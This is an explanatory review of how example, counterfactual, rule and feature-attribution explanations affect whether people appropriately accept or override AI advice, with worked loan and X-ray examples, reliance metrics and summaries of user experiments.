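# Comparing example, counterfactual, rule and feature-attribution explanations as aids to appropriate reliance on AI advice

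## The explanation formats and what it means to rely on advice appropriately

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model makes a prediction about a case and a person who has seen the prediction makes the decision. For example, a loan officer sees a forecast that an applicant will default, or a judge sees an estimate of the chance that police will arrest a defendant again. One reason to keep a person in the process is legal. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. Another reason is the hope of complementary performance, which means that the person with the advice decides more accurately than either the person or the model would alone. This requires the person to overrule the model in some of the cases where it is wrong and mostly follow it where it is right.

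A bare prediction gives a person little help in judging whether it is correct. Explainable AI, a field that builds methods for making a model's behaviour understandable, can add scores for each input, similar past cases, a typical case, a change that would flip the answer, or a rule. Researchers have compared these formats in experiments. For a decision-maker, it matters whether any format helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice or only makes them accept more of both.

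### One loan applicant, explained six ways

Dana, an invented loan applicant, spends 45% of income on debt repayments and has missed three payments in the past year. An illustrative model with only these two inputs puts Dana's chance of default at 65%, against an average of 22% over all applicants. Since 65% is above one half, the advice to the loan officer is "will default".

Global feature importance, the coarsest explanation, ranks the inputs for the model as a whole. It might give debt share 60 points and missed payments 40, and the loan officer would see those same two numbers beside every applicant. A common way to compute them is to shuffle the values of one input, such as debt share, among the applicants and measure how much the model's accuracy falls.

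Two methods dominate feature attribution for single cases. One is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered copies of the case by switching features off at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache count towards the prediction while the absence of fatigue counts against it. The linear model only has to match the real one near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the real model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

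The other method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It is based on Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint payoff among players in game theory. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for this case, which for Dana is the 43 points between 22% and 65%. Suppose the model's average prediction is 40% for people with Dana's debt share and 35% for people with three missed payments. If debt is counted first, it adds 18 points and missed payments add the remaining 25. If missed payments are counted first, they add 13 and debt adds 30. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives debt 24 points and missed payments 19. The number of orders grows quickly with the number of inputs, so in practice software estimates the averages. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations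 that add up in this way, only Shapley values also give zero to absent features and never lower a feature's score when its contribution to the model grows. With photographs, the features are pixels or patches, and the scores are shown as a heat map.

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the loan officer other applicants similar to Dana. The software measures the distance from Dana to every case in the training data and retrieves the closest, perhaps one person with a 43% debt share and three missed payments and another with 47% and two. Raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity between pictures, so Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, compared the activity that each picture produces in a late layer of the neural network and showed the two training pictures with the most similar activity. They left the neighbours unlabelled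 to keep the information comparable with a heat map. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, printed both the model's prediction and the true outcome beside each neighbour. The loan officer needs those labels to see whether the model erred on people like Dana.

A prototype is also a case, but it represents a whole class. For example, every applicant the model classifies as a defaulter is compared with the same typical defaulter. One method picks the class member with the smallest total distance to all the others. Some image models instead learn typical parts during training, such as the shape of a beak, and match new pictures against them.

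For a counterfactual explanation, the software searches altered versions of Dana's data for the one closest to the original that gets the opposite prediction. It might find that the model would have predicted repayment if Dana's repayments were 32% of income, even with three missed payments. A rule-based explanation gives conditions that guarantee the prediction, or nearly so. For example, if repayments exceed 40% of income and the applicant missed at least two payments, the model predicts default. The software can build such a rule one condition at a time, drawing many cases that satisfy it and checking that the model gives the same prediction for, say, 95% of them. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so an applicant outside it, such as one with repayments at 38% of income and three missed payments, may still get the same prediction.

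Everything in these displays describes the model, except the outcomes printed for the neighbours. Dana may still repay, and the loan officer has to judge whether that will happen while looking at the display.

### Accepting more advice and telling good advice from bad

The usual standard is that people, including the loan officer, should follow AI advice if and only if it is correct, and override it otherwise (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. An explanation can reduce one while increasing the other, so higher acceptance alone doesn't show that reliance has become more appropriate.

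An invented yes/no task shows how this can mislead. People who see only the advice accept 70% of it when it is correct and 40% when it is incorrect. Display A raises both rates steeply. Display B raises the first and lowers the second. With two possible answers, rejecting incorrect advice means giving the right answer, so final accuracy is

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

where p is how often the AI is right, H is the share of correct advice that people accept, and F is the share of incorrect advice that they accept.

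| | Accept correct advice (H) | Accept incorrect advice (F) | Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 70% | 40% | 68% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Display A | 90% | 69% | 78.2% | 60.5% | 0.79 | −0.89 |
| Display B | 80% | 30% | 78% | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

With the better AI, displays A and B each add about ten points. With the weaker AI, B still adds ten, but A does harm. A beats plain advice only if the AI is right more than about 59% of the time, because A only pushes people towards whatever the AI recommends.

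The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for separating how well an observer tells signal from noise from how readily the observer reports a signal. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice by treating acceptance of correct advice as a hit and acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, also uses, are

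d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures discrimination. The criterion, c, measures the general readiness to accept, and a negative value means that people lean towards accepting. For advice only, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 0.78. Display A leaves that almost untouched and moves c a long way. Display B does the reverse.

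These formulas assume that the evidence people perceive follows two normal curves of equal spread, and this assumption affects the conclusion about A. Under the normal model, people discriminate about as well with an H of 90% and an F of 69% as with 70% and 40%, because the same level of discrimination produces a smaller gap as both rates approach 100%. Simply subtracting F from H would suggest that A damaged discrimination, since it cut the gap from 30 points to 21.

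Some studies measure appropriate reliance as a single percentage, the share of cases in which people either followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice. In a yes/no task this equals final accuracy, so Display A would score a ten-point improvement in appropriate reliance with the better AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. The researchers warn against reading these gains as better discrimination between correct and incorrect advice, since the effect on following advice did not measurably differ between the two.

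Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the if-and-only-if standard leads to contradictions. Display A with the better AI is an example. People using it are right 78.2% of the time and the AI alone is right 80% of the time, so they would do better to accept all of the AI's advice, which looks like underreliance. But 13.8 of their 21.8 percentage points of error come from accepting incorrect advice, which looks like overreliance. The standard also treats all mistakes alike, whether people followed the AI when it was only slightly more likely than they were to be right or when it was very probably wrong.

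Their alternative compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. They illustrate it with an imagined study in which 200 people each judge 20 defendants, first alone and then with advice. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. Suppose that always following either the AI or the person, whichever is more accurate overall, gives 70% accuracy, that the rational decision-maker would reach 80%, and that the participants reach 72%. Suppose also that the rational decision-maker would reach 79% if held to the participants' reliance level but free to choose the best cases for accepting advice. Of the ten points that good use of both sources could add, participants lose one by accepting the wrong amount of advice (reliance loss)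 and seven by accepting it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

This is a cleaner separation than d′ provides because it weights errors by their consequences, but it is harder to estimate. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, a benchmark based on the study's own data is computed with nearly perfect hindsight, so Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

### Why people answer twice

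In a one-stage design, people see the case and the advice together and answer once, so they may agree with the AI without having used its advice. For example, someone who ignores the advice and is right 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's, will appear to accept 75% of correct advice and 25% of incorrect advice, for a d′ of 1.35.

A two-stage design records an answer before the advice appears and lets the person revise it afterwards. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, based two measures on it:

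RAIR = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right)

RSR = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

RAIR and RSR stand for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both range from 0 to 1 and depend on the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice, which a one-stage design doesn't collect.

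| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Raises RAIR |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Lowers RAIR (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Raises RSR |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Lowers RSR (overreliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four patterns in which the person's first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. If the person already agrees with the AI and keeps the same answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. The older approach, which looks only at the advice and the final answer, counts a shared mistake as overreliance even though the person made it before seeing the advice.

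RAIR and RSR together measure discrimination, which is how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. When a person and the AI disagree on a yes/no task, exactly one of them is right, so RAIR is the hit rate for switching to the AI's answer and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. For these disagreements, d′ is z(RAIR) + z(RSR). Suppose an explanation raises RAIR from 30% to 50% and lowers RSR from 85% to 70%. Although the higher RAIR looks like a success, d′ only rises from 0.51 to 0.52, which means people have become more willing to switch but almost no better at judging when they should.

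What that does to final accuracy depends on the AI. Berger and colleagues give a formula for it, which in terms of RAIR and RSR is

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × RSR + (1 − h) × a × RAIR

where h is the person's accuracy alone and a is the AI's. It assumes that the two make independent errors and that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares. For a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the extra switching lifts accuracy from 67.8% to 72.4%. With an AI that is right half the time, accuracy slips from 61.5% to 61.0%.

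Other measures from two-stage studies capture only whether people accept the AI's advice, regardless of whether it was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance in some form and found each fraction in eight of them. Twenty of the 22 used a two-stage design, at least in part.

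Answering before seeing the advice may change people's behaviour, since they could cling to their first answer. It also differs from many workplaces, where the advice is on the screen from the start. It is unclear how much answering first changes behaviour. In a re-arrest prediction experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, accuracy did not clearly differ between people who answered first and people who saw the advice immediately.

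### Averaging over cases or over people

The value of RAIR or RSR can also change by many percentage points depending on whether it is calculated from all cases pooled together or averaged across participants. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two participants who each judge two cases, and the AI is right in both. Participant A is initially wrong on one case and does not switch to the AI's answer. Participant B is initially wrong on both and switches both times. Pooling the cases gives two switches out of three chances, a RAIR of 67%. Averaging the participants' rates of 0% and 100% gives 50%.

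Pooling gives weaker participants more influence on RAIR, because they are wrong more often and so supply more of the cases. It gives stronger participants more influence on RSR, because they are right more often. If two groups in an experiment differ in skill by chance, their pooled figures can differ even when no participant would behave differently under the other display.

Averaging over participants is also a problem because RSR is undefined (zero divided by zero) for anyone whose first answer was never right when the AI was wrong. Casolin and colleagues enter 50% in such cases because they take it to represent neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. The choice is defensible, but it pulls averages towards the middle: nine people at 90% and one at an assigned 50% average 86%. This matters most in short experiments. In their study, each person saw 12 cases and the AI was wrong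 on five, so each RSR rested on at most five decisions.

### What the advice-only group is for

An advice-only condition is a group that gets the same cases and predictions as the other groups but no explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included one, with 100 people seeing plain advice and 99 seeing advice with the influential words highlighted. Casolin and colleagues included one alongside their three explanation groups. Many comparisons of formats have no such group, so they can't show whether any of the formats improves on advice alone.

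Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with advice and a counterfactual. The ten-point gain is the combined effect of the advice and the counterfactual. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the advice alone might have raised accuracy by ten points, or it might have raised it by fifteen and the counterfactual might have lowered it by five. A comparison with unaided people cannot show which happened.

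Comparing formats only with each other leaves a different gap, which appears if the advice-only row is removed from Displays A and B. With the better AI, both formats score 78%, so a reader would naturally conclude that format makes no difference. In fact, each format is ten points above plain advice, and they achieve that gain in opposite ways. With the weaker AI, B beats A by 14.5 points. B is 10 points above plain advice and A is 4.5 points below it, but without the advice-only row a reader would credit the whole difference to B.

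Chen and colleagues compared two explanation formats with each other and with unaided performance. This design can rank the formats and show whether people do better with advice and an explanation than with no help, but it cannot show whether adding the explanation helped more than the advice alone.

A two-stage study still needs a group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. People's first answers show what they would have done with no AI, so the change from first to final answer mixes the effect of the prediction with the effect of the explanation. RAIR has the same limitation. If people who see an explanation switch to the AI's correct answer in half of the cases where they were first wrong, only a comparison with the prediction-only group can show how often they would have switched anyway.

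## What an explanation can add in theory

Software computes all of these explanations from the case, the model and the training data, so it is not obvious what a loan officer who already has Dana's file and the model's prediction could learn from them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to find the most that anyone could gain from the available information, and treats that gain as an upper limit on what any explanation can achieve.

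### An ideal decision-maker gains nothing

In this framework, a decision task consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each action in each state, and the prior probability of each state. In one example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a patient who doesn't, and 0.5 for no biopsy. The framework also includes how often each thing the physician might see occurs together with the disease. The ideal agent knows all these frequencies, uses Bayes' rule to update on what it sees, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

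Suppose that 30% of patients have the disease. An agent who knows only this does best by never ordering a biopsy, which earns 0.50, whereas ordering one for everyone would earn 0.30. Now suppose that 40% of X-rays show a shadow, and that 60% of the patients with a shadow have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. The ideal agent orders biopsies only for the patients with a shadow and earns 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54, so the X-ray is worth 0.04.

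Next, add a model's prediction and a heat map that highlights the shadow. The heat map is a fixed function of the X-ray and the prediction, so an agent who has both could have drawn it. This means that

P(disease | X-ray, prediction, heat map) = P(disease | X-ray, prediction)

and if the probability doesn't change, neither does the best action. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove the general result from a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal by processing another, the processed signal cannot be worth more than the original in any decision. The prediction drops out in the same way, because the model computed it from the X-ray.

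An explanation can therefore only help people who perform worse than an ideal agent would with the same inputs. At best, it raises their performance to that agent's level, and this limit is the same for feature attributions, examples, counterfactuals and rules.

### Three values, and an example with chest X-rays

The theoretical value is the ideal agent's payoff with the inputs minus its payoff with no information. It depends on the task, not the explanation. If it is close to zero, nobody gains much by telling cases apart, so there is little point in testing any explanation format.

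The human-complementary value accounts for what people already know by measuring how much the ideal agent gains from seeing the inputs when it has already seen the person's own decision. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material reduces the ideal agent's average error in estimating the price by 24.2 percentage points. If the agent already has a person's price estimate, the reduction is only 9 points, because the estimate reflects much of the same information.

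The behavioural value is the average payoff of people who see the explanation minus the average payoff of people who see everything except the explanation. Measuring it requires an advice-only condition. It is negative if the explanation does harm, and it can exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by taking the same action every time.

In the 2026 revision, Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply the framework to chest X-rays from hospital records. The state is whether a patient's blood tests indicate a heart problem, and a neural network predicts this from the X-ray. The theoretical value is about 0.12, roughly 25% of the payoff available with no information, so an explanation could help somewhat. They made the same calculation for earlier experiments on fake reviews and sentiment.

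They then estimated how much each explanation would help an ideal agent who saw it without the X-ray. They tried LIME, SHAP, the most similar X-ray with the same predicted label, and the most similar one with the other predicted label. They call the last a counterfactual, although it is a real patient's X-ray and not an altered version of the one being assessed. Both kinds of similar X-ray provided more information than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations provided far less than the X-ray itself.

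Guo, Ustun and Hullman warn that this ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice. Unlike a physician, the agent can't see the patient's own X-ray, so it naturally learns more from a neighbour, which is a whole X-ray that resembles the patient's, than from a map of influential regions. The estimates also depend on how the researchers grouped the data. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent that learned from each one separately would look infallible. To avoid this, the researchers sorted similar X-rays and similar explanations into clusters and estimated the disease rate in each.

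### What the ideal agent knows and a loan officer doesn't

The proof applies even when the explanation shows neighbours with their true outcomes. Once the training data are fixed, Dana's file determines which neighbours the software retrieves, and therefore which outcomes it shows. The ideal agent gains nothing from those outcomes because it already knows how often people like Dana default.

A real loan officer does not know this. Suppose a new officer considers every default rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for people like Dana, which gives an average estimate of 50%. If the display shows two close neighbours who both repaid, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 25%. The same two neighbours would lower an experienced officer's estimate only from 65% to 59%, if that estimate carries the weight of 20 past cases.

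So printed outcomes can greatly help people who know little, but they can also mislead them. If 65% of people like Dana default, two of them picked at random will both have repaid 12% of the time, and the new officer might then override a sound prediction. The model has usually learned from far more cases than the two on the screen, and it learned from those two as well. If the display also gives the model's predictions for the neighbours, as it did in the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues, the officer can see whether the model went wrong on similar people, which is better evidence of an error. This record still overstates the model's accuracy if the neighbours come from the training data, where models usually make fewer errors than on new cases.

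People also fall short of the ideal in other ways. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe a misinformed decision-maker, who perceives the case imprecisely and may find SHAP scores easier to use than the raw inputs. A misoptimising decision-maker has accurate beliefs but chooses somewhat erratically. They could use an explanation to decide how far to trust the prediction, for instance by checking whether it highlights the inputs they would have used. An uninformed decision-maker does not know how cases, predictions and outcomes are related, so an explanation is useless to them unless it includes information about the outcome itself, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

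### The model's boundary and the task's boundary

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result for a person who knows nothing about the task. The paper distinguishes the model boundary, which separates cases by how the model classifies them, from the task boundary, which separates them by their true answers. The model is wrong about the cases between the two boundaries.

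Dana's counterfactual marks a point on the model boundary. For people with three missed payments, the prediction flips when debt repayments fall to 32% of income. Suppose such people actually default only when repayments exceed 50% of income. The model is wrong about everyone between 32% and 50%, including Dana at 45%. The screen shows the loan officer the 32% threshold but not the 50% one.

Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from the model can help people guess a prediction they haven't seen. Once they have seen the prediction, the explanation cannot help them find the true answer or recognise an error unless they already know something about the task. The researchers imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with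 sport, but cannot judge whether the connection makes sense.

This theorem doesn't cover outcomes shown beside neighbouring examples, because those outcomes don't come from the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations, such as a statement that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies heavily on a particular word.

Explanations derived from the model alone can help people only through their intuitions about relevance and mechanism. Relevance is whether the model should use an input at all, and mechanism is whether the input affects the prediction in the right way. For example, a loan officer might know that a larger debt share should not make repayment more likely. Chen, Liao and colleagues found three ways intuition leads people to override advice.

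Intuition can also be wrong. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake, because people inventing a stay at a Chicago hotel are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Someone who sees "Chicago" highlighted may dismiss a correct prediction as silly. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that people could instead learn the pattern from such explanations and use it on later reviews.

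An experiment with 242 people shows that intuition affects how often people accept advice. Participants judged from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and saw a model's prediction with one of the two inputs highlighted. When the researchers renamed the inputs "feature A" and "feature B", people agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% under the real names.

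The researchers also looked at 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with predictions that fitted a person's education 90.7% of the time when the display highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age. When the prediction went against the person's education, they agreed at most 25% of the time, so the highlight mattered much less than the prediction. The researchers invented the predictions and showed everyone a highlight, so the experiment measures acceptance and cannot show whether highlights help people catch errors.

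### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's prediction. In the paper's main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit and draws the route. Finding a route can take a long search, but tracing one takes moments, so a person can accept the valid routes and save their effort for the other mazes. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where a solution seems hard to find but is quick to check. The check can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, because a valid route may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

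A loan officer can't check Dana's prediction like this. SHAP scores show how the model arrived at 65%, but they can't confirm a default that hasn't happened. Fok and Weld describe two ways in which attributions fail:

- The model can be wrong for a plausible reason. For example, it might classify a damning film review as positive and highlight the sincere praise in its opening lines.
- The model can be right for a bad reason. A person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer, and even one who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

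They accept that attributions sometimes expose a gross flaw, such as a cancer diagnosis based on an artefact outside the lung.

Chance also limits what an explanation can add. Two loan applicants may have identical files and predictions, yet one defaults and the other repays. No explanation can help someone tell them apart. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether people follow the more likely correct party, themselves or the AI, rather than by how the case turned out.

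As evidence, they classify 29 comparisons from published studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the people with AI advice achieved complementary performance. People with AI advice achieved it in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the prediction and a confidence score achieved it too.

The split is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were published. The five successes come from mazes and question answering, and none tested counterfactuals or rules. One, on trivia questions, included examples, which Chen, Feng and colleagues class as prototypes. Complementary performance is also a stricter test than better discrimination. Display B in the earlier invented example improved discrimination but would count as a failure here, because people using it were slightly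 less accurate than the better AI alone.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that people who know something about the task can gain from an explanation without being able to verify the answer. Suppose a loan officer knows that the AI is wrong in one case out of five, and that strange-looking attributions are three times as common when it is wrong. After seeing one, the officer should put the chance of an error at 43%, which is not enough to override the advice. The officer also notices something in Dana's file that is twice as common when the AI is wrong. Alone, this would raise the chance of an error from 20% to 33%. If the two clues are independent, together they raise it to 60%, which makes overriding the better choice even though the attribution hasn't verified the answer.

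The objection seems right in principle, and Fok and Weld leave some room for it by treating verification as a matter of degree. How much the objection matters depends on whether strange attributions are more common when the model is wrong, and whether people can recognise them.

### The effort of checking

People who could check an answer may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with a task against those of accepting the advice. If someone expects the AI to be wrong one time in five, and their checks always lead to the right answer, each check is worth 10 cents on average when a right answer pays 50 cents. When a right answer pays 1 cent, a check is worth a fifth of a cent, which justifies hardly any effort. On this account, an explanation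 reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze among four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted, and the route passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

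In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Participants who got the route in words ("left, up, right"), which takes more effort to follow, accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

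In the last experiment, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward in exchange for an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

These experiments had an advice-only condition, so they isolate the effect of the explanation. The written directions are especially informative because they allow the same verification as the highlighted route but take more work. Being able to verify an answer is therefore not enough. Fok and Weld also consider the effort that verification takes, so the two accounts are compatible.

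The mazes differ from loans in ways that favour the explanation. Each maze had a definite answer, and every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw, so nobody saw a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to uncertain outcomes, or to ordinary highlights, which show only part of how a model works.

### Implications for each format

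The table applies the three accounts to decisions like Dana's. Its columns cover, in order, verification (Fok and Weld), intuition (Chen, Feng and colleagues) and effort (Vasconcelos and colleagues).

| Format | Can people verify the answer? | What must people already know? | Does it make checking easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | No, though it may expose a gross flaw | Which inputs should matter, and in which direction | Rarely: it is quick to read, but the case is as hard to judge as before |
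| Nearest neighbours or prototypes | Partly, if they come with true outcomes and the outcomes agree | Without outcomes, which similarities matter; with outcomes, less | Yes for pictures that people can compare at a glance, less so for long texts |
| Counterfactual | No, it only shows where the model's answer flips | Whether the change should flip the true answer | Only if few inputs change and the change looks wrong |
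| Rule | No, it only shows that the model's answer follows from the conditions | Exceptions to the rule | Only if the rule is short and people can think of exceptions |

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict about feature attributions. If explanations help people by letting them verify advice, attributions should do little for any loan officer, because nobody can confirm a forecast from them. Attributions should help experienced officers more than new ones if the benefit depends on intuition. An experiment could compare these predictions by giving both groups the same forecasts with and without attributions.

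For explanations that show similar past cases, the most useful comparison is between showing those cases with their true outcomes and showing them without. The outcomes add information about the task but very little to read. If people are better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice when they see the outcomes, the gain comes from what they learned about similar cases rather than from having examples to look at.

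## Experiments on recidivism, forest cover, income and loans

If people must know something about a task before an explanation can help them, explanations should work better on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four explanation formats on one task of each kind. In the familiar task, 782 people judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the unfamiliar one, 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover.

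### One familiar task and one unfamiliar task

Each participant worked through 32 cases in a two-stage design. The advice-only group saw just the model's prediction. Each of the other four groups also saw one of global feature importance, feature attribution (Wang and Yin call it feature contribution), nearest neighbours or counterfactuals. The model's confidence was high in some cases and low in others.

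Wang and Yin looked for three benefits: a better understanding of the model, awareness of when it is uncertain, and an appropriate level of trust. They distinguished appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust, which correspond to overreliance and underreliance.

Feature attribution did best on the familiar task. According to *Guided By AI*, a 2024 paper on visual analytics, the evidence suggests that attribution made people aware of the model's uncertainty and helped them trust the model appropriately.

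*Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2022 journal extension, reports three experiments with two types of model, one more complex than the other. Many of the explanations provided none of the three benefits on tasks that people knew little about. On tasks they knew more about, attribution provided more of the benefits than the other formats did, even when the model was complex. This makes it less likely that attribution only works for models simple enough to describe completely with a few scores.

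Wang and Yin attribute the contrast between the tasks to people's knowledge of the subject. But with only one task of each kind, the effect of knowledge can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the tasks. The inputs are different, the model may make different kinds of mistakes, and people may feel differently about letting a computer judge a person than identify trees. The extension added models but still compared only two kinds of decision.

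The 83% figure also measures how much people think they know about crime, not how well they can predict it. In an experiment described below, people who predicted reoffending without AI were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sample size may also explain a little of the contrast. If the groups were equal in size, about 156 people per format judged defendants and about 112 judged forests. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the larger groups would have about a 66% chance of detecting the same effect in the smaller ones. A benefit that appears on only one task is therefore weak evidence that the effect differs between tasks. Other experiments on familiar tasks can help check whether it does.

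### What the advice adds and what the explanation adds

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, also studied reoffending. They trained a model on public records that the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in many US courts. The model was mediocre. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, it would assign the higher risk to the one who reoffended about 68% of the time.

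The 559 participants each saw 30 defendants and rated the risk of another crime from 0 to 10, in a one-stage design. The researchers divided them into six groups:

- One group saw only the defendant's profile.
- One also saw the model's score from 0 to 10, without an explanation.
- Two saw the score with SHAP attributions. The complete version listed the inputs that raised the risk and those that lowered it, in order of importance. The selective version showed only the most important input on each side.
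- Two saw the score with three counterfactuals, each on the other side of the line between high risk (above 5) and lower risk. The diverse version could change any of the model's six inputs. The selective version could change only age, prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour.

The researchers scored each prediction with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They subtracted it from 1 so that higher is better:

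prediction score = average of 1 − (f − o)²

where f is the predicted probability (a rating of 7 counts as 0.7) and o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 otherwise. They then calculated how far each display moved people from their unaided performance towards the model's:

gain = (S_t − S_B) ÷ (S_R − S_B)

where S_t is the average score of the group with that display, S_B is the average for people who saw only the profile, and S_R is the model's own score. A gain of 0 means that people did no better than they would have without the model, and a gain of 1 means that they did as well as the model.

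| What people saw with the profile | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and complete attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and selective attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

All four explanation groups did significantly better than people who saw only the profile, but none did significantly better than people who saw the model's score without an explanation, so the improvement came from the score.

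The gain measure makes small differences look large, so the lower gains are only weak evidence that explanations, and counterfactuals most of all, did harm. The model scored 0.80, and the published figures imply that unaided people scored about 0.71, so the whole gain range from 0 to 1 covers only about 0.09 on the prediction score. The drop in gain from 0.56 to 0.38 is less than 0.02 on the prediction score. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the explanations did not significantly improve on the plain score, which does not show that they made people worse.

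Someone who answered 5 for every defendant would have a prediction score of 0.75, whatever the defendants did. People with the model's help did about as well as that, and people without it did worse. This is partly because the scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The result also means that these participants had little predictive skill for an explanation to build on.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues found much the same with rules generated by a method called anchors (*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, 2021). Half of their 300 participants judged whether defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend, and the other half judged whether people in US census data had high or low incomes. On each task, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw its prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule. Everyone judged 50 cases after 10 practice cases and learned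 after each answer whether it was correct.

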